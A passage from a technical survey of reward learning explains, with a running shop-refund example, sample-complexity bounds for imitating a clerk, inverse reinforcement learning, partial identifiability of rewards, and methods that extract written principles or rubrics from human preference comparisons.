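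A standard's weight therefore can't exceed the number of standards, N. The weight of the owner's real standard rises each time the agent does worse than the clerk by that standard, and falls each time it does better. If 1 + k/4 is at least 4/3, which is true for k = 2 but not for k = 1, each rise is by at least as large a factor as each fall. The agent's net shortfall, meaning the number of requests where it does worse than the clerk minus the number where it does better, is then at most log N/log(1 + k/4). With 34,281 standards and two answers per request, the net shortfall is at most 25 requests over a log of any length, even if the clerk is terrible.

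The table gives the number of demonstrations needed for clerks of any quality, up to constants and without the terms for δ.

| What the agent must match | One answer | k answers, for k ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's value under the owner's standard | log N/ε² | log N/(ε log k) |
| The clerk's value under every candidate standard at once | log N/ε² | log N/ε |

Most of the benefit comes from the second answer, because the term is divided by log k, which grows slowly. Going from two answers to 16 reduces the term by a factor of four. Joshi and colleagues had already found the log k saving for faultless clerks, and Chakraborty and Ma extended it to all clerks.

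These results assume that somebody reliably picks the best answer. This assumption is reasonable when the answers are computer programs with good tests or proofs that software can check. In the shop, an agent that always listed all five possible answers would score perfectly but leave every decision to the owner.

### Satisfying every candidate standard

An owner who hasn't settled on a standard might want one policy that does as well as the clerk under every candidate standard. With k answers, the agent still needs a number of demonstrations proportional to only 1/ε, but a larger k may no longer reduce that number.

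The proof divides rare kinds of request into groups of k. For each group, a candidate standard allows only one of 2k answers to one kind of request and any answer to the others. If a kind of request is missing from the log, the agent cannot tell which of the 2k answers the clerk would give, and its own k answers cover at most half of them.

If a single standard is fixed in advance, the agent does worse only when the log is missing the one kind in a group that this standard is strict about. If the agent has to do well under every candidate standard, any missing kind is a problem, because some candidate is strict about that kind. Suppose a group has k = 20 kinds and each appears in the log three times on average. The chance that a given kind is missing is about 5%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 is missing is about 64%. To bring the expected number of missing kinds down to one,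 each kind has to appear about ln k times on average. The log must therefore be longer by a factor of about log k, which cancels the saving.

Chakraborty and Ma prove that this loss is unavoidable in general when ε is small compared with both 1/k and the clerk's worst shortfall under any candidate standard. If the clerk's answers are optimal under every candidate standard, the agent can avoid the loss without a log by giving the answer with the highest total score across the candidates.

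### Matching the clerk without naming the rule

A learner that sees only approvals can't determine whether the owner has a 30-day deadline or none, however many it sees. The agent here also gets no examples marked unacceptable, but it succeeds after a limited number of demonstrations because it never has to identify the rule. If the candidate standards are "cash only" and "cash or credit", both allow cash, so the weighted vote chooses cash from the first request onwards. The agent makes no mistakes and never finds out whether store credit is acceptable. Similarly, it always sends the template letter, because that is the only letter that standards A and B both allow.

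The log is also more informative than a list of approvals because it includes the answer to every request, including refusals. A file of paid refunds would omit a customer who asked after 90 days, while the full log shows what the clerk told them. If no customer in the log waited that long, the agent may handle such a request badly. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers only average performance on the same stream of requests, where such late requests are probably rare.

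Matching the clerk's value can even be easier than predicting the clerk. If the owner accepts any answer and the clerk has an arbitrary favourite for each kind of request, every policy is perfect, but a log covering half the kinds doesn't help predict the clerk's favourites for the rest. Joshi and colleagues argue that developers should therefore care less about reproducing the distribution of experts' answers. They would prefer that, where experts disagree, a model give a fuller answer that reflects the uncertainty instead of imitating the mix of opinions in its training data.

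An agent trained this way would be a poor auditor. If another clerk offered store credit, some of the surviving standards might allow it and others might not, and more demonstrations from the cash-paying clerk would never show which standards were correct.

All of these bounds require a known, finite set of reward functions that contains the owner's. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) goes beyond finite sets by replacing the logarithm of the set's size with a complexity measure similar to the VC dimension. It gives the best possible limit on mistakes under three kinds of feedback.

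The finite bounds are not very reassuring for neural networks. Joshi and colleagues suggest treating R as the set of all possible settings of a network that scores answers. If each parameter takes 32 bits, log₂|R| is at most 32 times the number of parameters, so a network with a billion parameters would need up to 640 billion demonstrations at ε = 0.05. It would also be impossible to implement the method directly, because it would have to store a separate weight for each possible setting of the network. Joshi and colleagues hope that a practical approximation exists, but it is not known whether one would beat ordinary fine-tuning.

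The guarantee also fails if the requests change. If the shop starts selling downloads, the clerk's old answers may no longer be available, and the agent will need to know what the owner was trying to achieve.

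## Recovering a reward from behaviour and comparisons

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a person's aims from a record of their behaviour, such as the clerk's log, and expresses those aims as a reward function. The clerk may have wanted to keep regular customers or avoid fraud, for example. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and looks for the policy that earns the most reward.

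### From choices to rewards

Handling a request can take several steps, such as asking for a photo, waiting for it and then paying. At each step the case is in some *state* s, the clerk takes an action a, and the case moves to a new state s'. The *return* of the whole sequence is

G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

where R is the reward function and the *discount factor* γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

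To infer R from the clerk's actions, the agent needs a model of how the clerk chooses actions given a reward. If the agent assumes that the clerk always takes a best action, a reward of zero for everything fits any log, because all actions are then equally good. *Boltzmann rationality* instead assumes that people can make mistakes, but that mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward. This assumption also lets the agent learn more from the data. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to e^(βQ(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking a and acting as well as possible afterwards, and β measures how sensitive the person is to reward. If a refund is worth 2, store credit 1 and refusal 0, a clerk with β = 1 chooses them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. A clerk with β = 2 chooses them 87%, 12% and 2% of the time.

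The same idea applied to two options gives the *Bradley–Terry model* of comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(βG_A) / (e^(βG_A) + e^(βG_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G_A − G_B)))

Solving for the gap in return gives G_A − G_B = ln(p/(1−p))/β, where p is the probability of preferring A. Suppose the owner prefers store credit to refusal 73% of the time. Since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1, the gap is about 1 if β = 1. If the owner's choices are twice as sensitive to reward (β = 2), the same 73% implies a gap of 0.5. Comparisons therefore determine the product of β and the reward, but not each separately. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) mostly leaves β out for this reason. The unknown scale doesn't matter when the agent only needs to find the best option.

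The model also makes testable predictions. If the owner also prefers a refund to store credit 73% of the time, the two gaps add up to 2, so the owner should prefer a refund to refusal 88% of the time.

### What unlimited data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which reward functions remain possible given unlimited data of various kinds. When several remain, the reward is *partially identifiable*. This may not matter, because the remaining reward functions may all lead to the same behaviour.

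Two reward functions can differ harmlessly when one adds a bonus that a later penalty cancels. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and one function adds an extra 9 when a case reaches the state "photo received" and subtracts an extra 10 on the step that leaves it. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9 and the total is zero. If the case waits in that state, subtracting 1 for each step of waiting keeps the total at zero. In general, let Φ(s) be any number for each state s, with zero for states where the case is over. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s' is called *potential shaping*, and it never changes which policies are best.

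Another difference between reward functions is harmless only while conditions stay the same. Suppose the clerk often sends replacements, and the courier loses half of them. One reward function gives 2 for a replacement that arrives and 0 for one that gets lost. Another, absurdly, gives 0 for arrival and 2 for loss. Sending a replacement is worth 1 on average under both, so they predict the same behaviour from the clerk.

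The shop now hires a courier that loses only 10%. Sending a replacement is worth 1.8 under the sensible reward function and 0.2 under the absurd one. If a cash refund is worth 0.8, an agent with the absurd reward function would stop sending replacements once the courier became reliable. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the probabilities of the outcomes change. For any value we choose for an action under the new conditions, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that value. The result requires that the reward can depend on the outcome as well as the action. Watching the clerk work with both couriers would remove the ambiguity in this example, because the two averages determine both rewards.

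| Unlimited feedback | What stays undetermined | Enough to find a best policy? | Still enough if the odds of the same outcomes change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of an expert who uses every best action | everything except which actions are best | yes | no |
| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational person | potential shaping; the split of reward between chance outcomes | yes | no |
| Noisy comparisons of whole cases | potential shaping; steps that never occur | yes | yes |
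| Noisy comparisons of fragments of cases | steps that cannot occur | yes | yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | the scale, and sometimes everything but the order | not always | not always |

Comparisons handle the new courier better because the owner can compare a replacement that arrives with one that gets lost. Noisy comparisons can reveal more than noiseless ones, because an owner who never makes a mistake prefers arrival to loss every time, whether the difference in reward is 0.1 or 10. If the owner's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model, their frequency shows the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the exact form of the noise, and many other kinds of error would not reveal the size.

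### When comparisons of clips mislead

People usually compare short clips of behaviour. The standard model assumes they judge each clip by its *partial return*, the sum of rewards within it. Knox and colleagues show that in three situations, even unlimited comparisons of this kind between clips of equal length do not determine the best policy.

Noiseless comparisons between individual outcomes can't always show whether a risk is worth taking. In the simplest example, the agent can choose a safe option with a reward of 0, or a gamble that wins some amount half the time and loses 10 otherwise. The gamble is worth taking if the win is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. In both cases people prefer the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, so the comparisons are identical. Bradley–Terry noise removes the ambiguity in theory, because the size of the win affects how often people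 prefer the safe outcome to it. With β = 1, they would do so about once in 60,000 comparisons for a win of 11 and about once in 8,000 for a win of 9, so telling the two apart takes tens of thousands of comparisons. Asking people to compare the gamble itself with the safe option takes far fewer.

This failure can occur even without chance. Suppose refusing a request outright carries a penalty of 2, while asking for a photo and then paying takes two steps with a penalty of 0.5 each. If the penalty for each step were 1.5 instead, refusing would become the better policy. But people who compare single steps without error would give the same answers in both cases, because each step still has a smaller penalty than refusing outright.

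The second situation arises when cases can vary in length, with or without noise. Suppose each message in a conversation costs the shop 1, and people compare clips of three messages. If the cost of 1 is changed to a reward of 1, both clips in every pair gain 6, so every comparison comes out the same. But an agent with the original reward function closes cases quickly, while one with the altered function keeps the conversation going for as long as it can. The comparisons of fragments in the table avoid this problem because Skalse and colleagues allow fragments of any length, so one message can be compared with none.

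In the third, each clip is a single step and the discount factor γ is unknown. If a quick reply is worth 1 now and a careful one leads to a reward of 2 two steps later, the careful reply is better at γ = 0.9 (1.62 against 1) and worse at γ = 0.5 (0.5 against 1). Single-step rewards don't depend on γ, so comparing them gives no information about it. Knox and colleagues point out that, when they wrote, the best-known work on fine-tuning language models with human preferences used single-step clips.

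Their alternative assumes that people judge clips by *regret*, which measures how far the decisions fell short of the best available:

regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s,a)]

V(s) is the best expected return from state s, and the sum runs over the steps in the clip. People then prefer the clip with less regret, following the same logistic curve. Suppose a speeding car scrapes a brick wall but escapes a crash in one clip, while in another it drives straight at the wall and the clip ends just before the impact. Partial return favours the second clip because nothing bad has happened yet, whereas regret favours the first, as most people probably would. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine the set of best policies, with or without noise. They also collected comparisons from people watching clips of a simulated delivery task. The regret model predicted these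 comparisons better than partial return did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better policies.

Judging regret requires people to recognize good decisions, which gets harder as the task goes beyond their expertise. Regret also doesn't depend on luck, so sending a replacement has the same regret whether the parcel arrives or gets lost. Comparisons based on regret therefore no longer show which of those outcomes the owner wanted, and the absurd reward function in the courier example fits them again. These comparisons guarantee the right set of best policies only for the old courier.

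### Measuring how much the ambiguity matters

Sometimes the remaining reward functions disagree only slightly. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose measuring the disagreement for the reward's intended use. Their method keeps every reward function that fits the data and chooses the output with the smallest worst-case loss across them, whereas most existing methods pick one that fits and treat it as the true one.

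In the paper's example, a driver called Alice cares about three kinds of object on a road, and the task is to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The data are six pieces of feedback, some demonstrations and some comparisons. The reward functions that fit this feedback give values from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which is wrong by at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward function that fits could give an error of up to 1.64.

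Because the range includes zero, it also shows that six pieces of feedback don't settle which of the two policies Alice prefers. Picking one reward function arbitrarily would have hidden this. The method can't make the feedback more informative, and its guarantee holds only if the set contains the true reward function. Treating one mistaken comparison as certain could exclude that function. When the agent must act on the whole set, the same reasoning leads it to behave cautiously.

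### Separating aims from mistakes

Every method so far assumes that the learner knows how people turn rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. A pair (p, R) explains the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

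Any reward function at all can be part of such a pair. Whatever R is, there is a planner that ignores it and produces π. Suppose a clerk refunds damaged items and refuses everything else. This behaviour fits each of these explanations:

- The clerk wants nothing in particular and follows this routine regardless.
- The clerk values each of these actions for its own sake and always does what is most rewarding at that moment.
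- The clerk hates each of these actions and always does what is least rewarding.
- The clerk wants to treat customers fairly and is fairly good at it.
- The clerk wants to treat customers unfairly and fails in exactly the way that produces fair treatment.

Watching the clerk in more situations doesn't help, because all five explanations already match what the clerk would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how badly an agent that tries to serve the clerk's aims could do. For any policy the agent follows, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

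Preferring simple rules rescued learning when every refund rule was possible, so it is natural to try it here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. They argue in four steps:

1. A program for any pair that fits, plus a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward, is a program for the behaviour. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
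2. The first three explanations need little beyond a description of the behaviour. They are therefore among the shortest possible.
3. Reversing an explanation takes only two minus signs, one on the reward function and one inside the planner. The person who wants the opposite and always fails is about as simple as the person who wants what they appear to want.
4. A reasonable account of human aims and errors is much longer, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

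Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first three steps for "reasonable" programming languages, defined as those that need few extra symbols for basic operations such as adding a minus sign. The claims are false without that restriction, because someone could choose a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. They argue that counting running time as well as length doesn't change the main result.

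The fourth step is only a conjecture. The argument for it is that judgements about what counts as irrational vary between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person from moment to moment. If so, a reasonable explanation contains information that isn't in the behaviour, and a preference for simplicity counts against it. But the shortest description of what people do could be a description of what they want and how they go wrong. The first three explanations would then have to include that description to reproduce the behaviour, so the true pair might be slightly shorter than they are.

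Under the prior used earlier, in which a description of L bits gets weight 2^(−L), an explanation that is ten bits shorter is favoured by 1,024 to 1, and no amount of behaviour would change those odds. So when two explanations are about equally simple, the prior can still strongly favour either one. Which one it favours depends on the language. The two minus signs make the reversed explanation longer in a language that describes people by what they seek, and shorter in one that describes them by what they avoid. Armstrong and Mindermann have shown that a simplicity prior's success would depend on details of the language that nobody has a good way to choose, but not that such a prior must fail in every sensible language.

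Explicit assumptions about human error are more useful. If the clerk is Boltzmann-rational with a known, positive β, the results of Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited behaviour is enough to find a best policy under unchanged conditions. A positive β also rules out the reversed reward, because it means the clerk chooses better actions more often. However, the clerk's behaviour can't confirm that β is positive, since a clerk with the opposite aims and a negative β would act identically.

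The assumption also has to describe the errors people actually make. If a clerk keeps forgetting the two-year warranty on kettles and refuses customers with faulty ones, a learner that expects only random slips will conclude that the clerk wants to refuse them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that models specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infers them together with the person's preferences. They hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will determine the rest, but they don't prove it.

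They suggest that looking inside the decision process could also help. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker with a hand that loses only to four tens, although Bob seems very confident. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want him to win and be relying on his confidence. In this situation, opposite aims lead to the same action. An observer who could tell whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner would know which aim she had.

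### Modelling what the evaluator believed

A learner can explicitly model errors that come from evaluators' false beliefs. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and evaluators sometimes approved videos in which the hand was only in front of it. If the learner assumes the evaluators saw correctly, it will reward the hand for being in front of the ball. If it knows they believed the hand had grasped the ball, it can infer that they meant to reward grasping.

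In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume that an evaluator cares about certain features of behaviour and gives each a weight. The true value of a behaviour is the weighted sum of its features. The evaluator's score uses the same weights, but applies them to the features the evaluator *believes* are present. If the learner knows those beliefs, each score is a linear equation in the unknown weights.

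Lang and Forré illustrate this with an evaluator who reviews code and cares about four features. The table shows how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present in each of four blocks of code. The scores are invented here to give the equations numbers. Block D contains a security vulnerability that the evaluator has missed.

| Code block | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
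|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The scores imply weights of −3 for syntax errors, 1 for simplicity and 4 for validity. A learner that used D's real features would also conclude that vulnerabilities have a weight of 0, because the vulnerable block got exactly the score that valid code should get. If the learner uses the evaluator's beliefs instead, none of its equations include the vulnerability weight. It avoids the false conclusion but cannot determine the weight, and a reward function that gives vulnerabilities a positive weight would fit the scores equally well.

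One more example can fix this. Suppose the evaluator also reviews block E, notices its vulnerability, believes it is otherwise like D and gives it −1. The weight of a vulnerability must then be −5. The evaluator's mistake about D does no harm, and the agent can use the recovered weight to penalize vulnerabilities that the evaluator would never spot.

In general, the ambiguity disappears if the real features of every possible behaviour are linear combinations of the features that the evaluator believed were present in the examples. Known relations between the reward weights can make up for missing examples. For example, if the learner knew that two features always have equal and opposite weights, it could work out one weight from the other.

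Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an exact list of the features an evaluator has in mind. They prove that a broader model also works if it *covers* the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of true values and scores that the true model can. But a broader model may leave more ambiguity, and the guarantee applies only if the examples remove all of it. They propose future experiments that build such a model from the internal representations of large pretrained models, which seem to translate into human concepts through simple linear maps. Their theory also assumes that evaluators give exact numerical scores, although an appendix extends it to choices between options.

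### How many comparisons are enough

The results above mostly concern unlimited data, and Skalse and colleagues call finite data an important open direction. For a finite set of candidate reward functions, the counting argument for labelled requests gives a usable bound. Suppose each possible reply to a customer has 30 yes/no attributes, such as whether it offers cash, and the reward function gives each attribute a weight of −1, 0 or 1. There are again 3^30 candidates, or 34,281 if the reward is sparse, with at most three nonzero weights.

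If the owner never makes a mistake, a comparison is a label on a pair of replies, with a tie as a third possible label. The earlier numbers therefore apply here too, again with 95% probability.

With Bradley–Terry noise, one surprising verdict no longer eliminates a candidate, so the agent chooses the reward function that makes the whole record most probable. If the owner prefers one reply with probability p and a wrong candidate predicts q, define their overlap as √(pq) + √((1−p)(1−q)). This equals 1 when p = q and is smaller otherwise. The chance that the wrong candidate makes n independent comparisons at least as probable as the true one does is at most the average overlap raised to the power n. Adding up these chances over N candidates shows that

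n ≥ 2(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

comparisons are enough to predict the owner's choice probabilities with a root-mean-square error of at most ε.

| Reward functions considered | Noiseless comparisons, 95% of verdicts right | Noisy comparisons, probabilities within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 attributes, any number of nonzero weights | 719 | about 7,190 |
| 30 attributes, at most three nonzero weights | 269 | about 2,690 |
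| 3,000 attributes, at most three nonzero weights | 546 | about 5,460 |

These figures assume that the true reward function is among the candidates, that the pairs are a random sample of those the agent will face later, and that the agent can search all the candidates. The noisy column also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is right and β is known. That model allows for random labelling errors, but labellers who want different things would violate it.

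Sparse rewards still take fewer comparisons to learn when the weights can be any number. In the standard theory of logistic regression, with d attributes and n comparisons, the average squared error in the estimated reward gaps shrinks in proportion to d/n. If only s attributes matter, the best achievable rate is about s·log(d/s)/n, so irrelevant attributes add little error. These rates hold only if the compared pairs vary in all the attributes and the reward gaps stay within a fixed range.

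The range matters because the size of a reward gap is hard to estimate when the owner almost always prefers the same reply. At β = 1, estimating a gap of 1 to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 1,950 comparisons of the same two replies. Estimating a gap of 5 equally precisely takes about 57,800, because the owner prefers the better reply 99.3% of the time.

Lazzati and Metelli bound the number of recorded runs their method needs to estimate how the policies behave, given a fixed set of error-free comparisons. This number grows with 1/ε², with the number of states and actions, and with the fifth power of the number of steps in a run. More runs reduce the error only to the limit set by the feedback, which was 0.82 in Alice's case. Reducing it further requires more feedback from Alice.

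## Extracting written principles from preference data

A shop owner can check a written policy, such as "refund damaged items, refuse refunds on purchases more than 30 days old", much more easily than a reward function made of 30 weights. Several recent methods treat such a text as the hypothesis and search for the one that best reproduces the preferences recorded in a set of comparisons.

Preference data doesn't include the reasons for each choice. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a comparison combines all the criteria into one choice, so it doesn't show which aspects of a response were right or wrong.

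### From choices to principles

In *constitutional AI*, a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge responses. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) instead start with people's choices between two responses and look for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce those choices. They measure *agreement*, the percentage of comparisons on which the model, given the principles, picks the same response as the person (guessing gives 50%).

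Their algorithm has five steps:

1. **Propose.** For each comparison, a language model sees both responses and the person's choice, and suggests rules of at most ten words that might explain it. One prompt asks specifically for rules that select bad responses, because a single prompt had trouble producing both kinds.
2. **Cluster.** Another model turns each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the algorithm groups the rules with similar numbers.
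3. **Remove duplicates.** The algorithm keeps one random rule from each group.
4. **Test.** For every rule and every comparison, the language model decides which response the rule favours, or that the rule doesn't apply.
5. **Filter.** The algorithm drops rules that don't help and, by default, rules that apply to less than 10% of the comparisons. It ranks the rest by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top n.

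Findeis and colleagues tried this on synthetic data that followed three known rules, and on three collections of human judgements about chatbot answers (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM). They used GPT-3.5-Turbo for the synthetic data and GPT-4o for the rest.

| Choices to reproduce | Comparisons used | Agreement with principles | Agreement without | Tested on new comparisons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
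| Prefer cats, green and lemon ice cream | 30 | 87% | 38% | no |
| Prefer truthful, helpful and polite answers | 30 | 92% | 100% | no |
| The same, with every choice reversed | 30 | 84% | 0% | no |
| AlpacaEval | 65 | 68% | 73% | yes |
| AlpacaEval, with every choice reversed | 65 | 66% | 27% | yes |
| One Chatbot Arena user | 12 | 93% | 83% | no |
| Another Chatbot Arena user | 9 | 94% | 89% | no |
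| PRISM, people from one region | 30 | 77% | 58% | no |
| PRISM, people from another region | 80 | 61% | 57% | no |

The principles help most when people's choices differ from what the model would choose anyway. In the reversed AlpacaEval test, they may have conveyed little more than "pick the worse answer", because simply reversing all of GPT-4o's usual verdicts would have scored 72%. They did outperform a small reward model fine-tuned on the same comparisons, which reached only 38%. The cats, green and lemon result is better evidence that the method can recover specific content. The results for individual users are very weak, because each user's gain amounts to about one comparison or less.

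Testing and filtering were essential. When Findeis and colleagues selected from the proposed principles at random instead, agreement on the reversed AlpacaEval choices fell from 66% to 41%. Many of the model's proposals were evidently plausible but useless.

### When two principles conflict

Suppose the shop's owner chooses between refunding and refusing for 20 requests. Twelve concern damaged items bought less than 30 days ago, and the owner always prefers a refund. The other eight concern undamaged items bought more than 30 days ago, and the owner always prefers a refusal. The method finds two principles:

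- Refund items that arrived damaged.
- Refuse purchases more than 30 days old.

Together the two principles reproduce all 20 choices. Then a customer asks for a refund on a kettle that arrived damaged, 45 days after buying it. The first principle favours a refund and the second a refusal. The 20 choices don't show whether the owner would put damage first, put the deadline first or decide by the price of the kettle, and neither would another thousand requests of the same two kinds.

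The agent's answer will depend on how it combines the principles. Counting the principles on each side gives a tie, and so does following the more accurate one, because both have been right every time. If the agent goes down the list in order, it will pay the refund, because the damage principle comes first, with 12 correct choices to the deadline principle's eight. But those numbers depend only on how many requests of each kind the owner saw. With eight damaged items and 12 late ones, the same owner would have produced the opposite order. A language model given both principles will use its own judgment to choose between them.

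Even duplicate principles can affect the outcome. If the list also contained "refund faulty goods", an agent that counts principles would decide two to one to pay for the kettle, and removing the duplicate would change that decision.

If an owner always puts the same principle first, one comparison about a late request for a damaged item would show which principle that is. But if one request in 20 concerns a damaged item and one in ten is late, independently, only one random request in 200 shows the conflict. Longer lists of principles make this worse, since five principles form ten pairs and 30 form 435. If the owner has a strict order of priority and the agent can ask about any pair in isolation, seven questions are enough to rank five principles, but ranking 30 takes at least 108.

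Principles conflict in only a minority of comparisons in real preference data too. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, took 21 principles from an earlier project that consulted the public, and used GPT-4o to decide which response each principle favoured in two datasets of human judgements about safety. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of comparisons, and in the rest they either favoured the same response or favoured neither. At that rate, a hundred comparisons would include 15 to 20 with a conflict, while 21 principles form 210 pairs that could conflict.

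Buyl and colleagues use these conflicts to estimate people's priorities. For each pair of principles, they count how often people side with one over the other. They then give each principle a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which principle people will favour, as a difference in reward predicts a choice in the Bradley–Terry model. The scores supply some of the information about priorities that the list leaves out. They can't describe the owner who decides by price, though, because each principle has the same score in every situation.

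### The text and whatever applies it

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much is missing from such lists. They divide the work among a *discoverer*, which proposes principles, an *annotator*, which decides which response each principle favours, and an *executor*, which combines these decisions into a verdict. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the executor is a language model that reads the whole list, so nobody can see how it combines the principles.

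Their experiments covered six language models and the same three collections of human judgements, using 520 or 800 comparisons to find the principles and 128 or 400 to test them. They selected lists of up to 30 principles and applied each list in five ways. They also tested a refined method, ICAI+, which discards weak principles early and rewrites mediocre ones using examples where they succeed and fail. The table gives average agreement with people's choices on the test comparisons.

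| Executor | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote of the applicable principles | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The applicable principle with the best record | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The first two scores in the original column are fairly close, but the language model and the majority vote, given the same list, reached the same verdict on only 73.4% of comparisons. Because each comparison has two options, exactly one of them must match the person's choice whenever they disagree. The scores imply that out of every 100 comparisons, the language model alone is right on about 15 and the majority vote alone on about 11. The same list therefore produces two substantially different policies.

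Clifford and colleagues attribute much of this to the principles. Some of the original ones were very narrow, such as preferring more specific hashtags, and others were vague. A majority vote can only count principles that apply, but a language model can fill the gaps with its own preferences, so some of its accuracy comes from the model and not from the list. Refined principles often include exceptions, such as favouring concrete details unless the user wanted a brief reply. With the refined principles, agreement between the two executors rose to 78.4%, and the difference in accuracy almost disappeared.

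How the principles combine can also be hard to write down. Anyone can read a decision tree by following its questions to a verdict. But Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 32,768 endpoints to reproduce a majority vote of 31 principles exactly, while one that follows a fixed order of priority needs only 63. A small tree will therefore tend to look like an order of priority even if people weigh all the principles together.

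Models also disagree about what a single principle means. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a comparison, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time for the original principles and 73.0% for the refined ones. A model that repeated the task agreed with its earlier answers 80.5% of the time. Clifford and colleagues attribute the gap to real differences in interpretation, which seems right, but a single model repeating the task would have produced most of the disagreement. None of the six models was among the strongest available in 2026, and stronger ones may interpret principles more consistently.

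The method therefore infers a text together with whatever applies it, much as a computer program has a definite effect only in a particular programming language. Findeis and colleagues saw this in the reversed AlpacaEval test, where principles written by GPT-4o gave 66% agreement when GPT-4o applied them and 39% when GPT-3.5-Turbo did. If the shop's owner approves a policy after watching one model apply it, replacing that model can change who gets a refund even if the policy's wording stays the same.

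The bounds for short descriptions also assume a fixed language, and even then they would require about 10,500 comparisons to support five ten-word principles written with a vocabulary of 32,768 words. A method that uses only 65 comparisons relies heavily on the language model's prior over which principles are plausible.

### Grading rubrics from small datasets

A *rubric* is a list of grading criteria, often with a weight for each. A judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted total, so the rubric specifies how the criteria combine. If damage has a weight of 2 in favour of a refund and lateness a weight of 1 against, the agent refunds the kettle. However, the owner's 20 choices don't determine these weights, because they fit just as well with the two weights swapped.

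*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extracts a rubric from 70 comparisons. For each comparison, a language model proposes criteria and checks whether a judge using them picks the preferred response. If not, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times. The method then selects criteria whose meanings differ as much as possible, and stops when further comparisons add little new. It ends with about 60 criteria, which it groups under five headings.

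The table shows average accuracy on four public benchmarks of human and expert preferences. In the first four rows, the judge is the same small model, Qwen3-8B.

| Judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 81.8% |
| With five example comparisons in the prompt | 79.3% |
| With principles from Inverse Constitutional AI | 84.5% |
| With the rubric from 70 comparisons | 84.6% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, a trained reward model | 82.0% |
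| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, a trained reward model | 90.9% |

As Xie and colleagues emphasize, their rubric beats the first Skywork model, which was the product of 26 million comparisons. But Qwen3-8B scored almost as well as that model without a rubric. The rubric, extracted from 70 comparisons, raised its score by 2.8 percentage points, leaving it well behind the other Skywork model and only 0.15 points ahead of the older method. More interestingly, five raw examples made the judge worse, while principles extracted from examples made it better.

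The method stops when new criteria resemble the old ones, which doesn't show that the judge balances them correctly. How the criteria are arranged also matters. Grouping the same criteria under headings raised the accuracy of a larger judge, Qwen3-32B, from 81.1% to 82.3% on one benchmark.

Other methods use far more data. *C2* (2026) starts from 5,000 comparisons and trains a reward model with both helpful and misleading rubrics. With Qwen3-8B it averages 78.5%, which matches its result with rubrics written by a model four times as large. The benchmarks differ from those of Xie and colleagues, so the averages aren't comparable. *C2* also reports that a trained reward model got worse when it used its own rubrics. *OpenRubrics* (2025) uses about 35,700 comparisons, according to Xie and colleagues, and keeps a rubric only if it reproduces the human choices.

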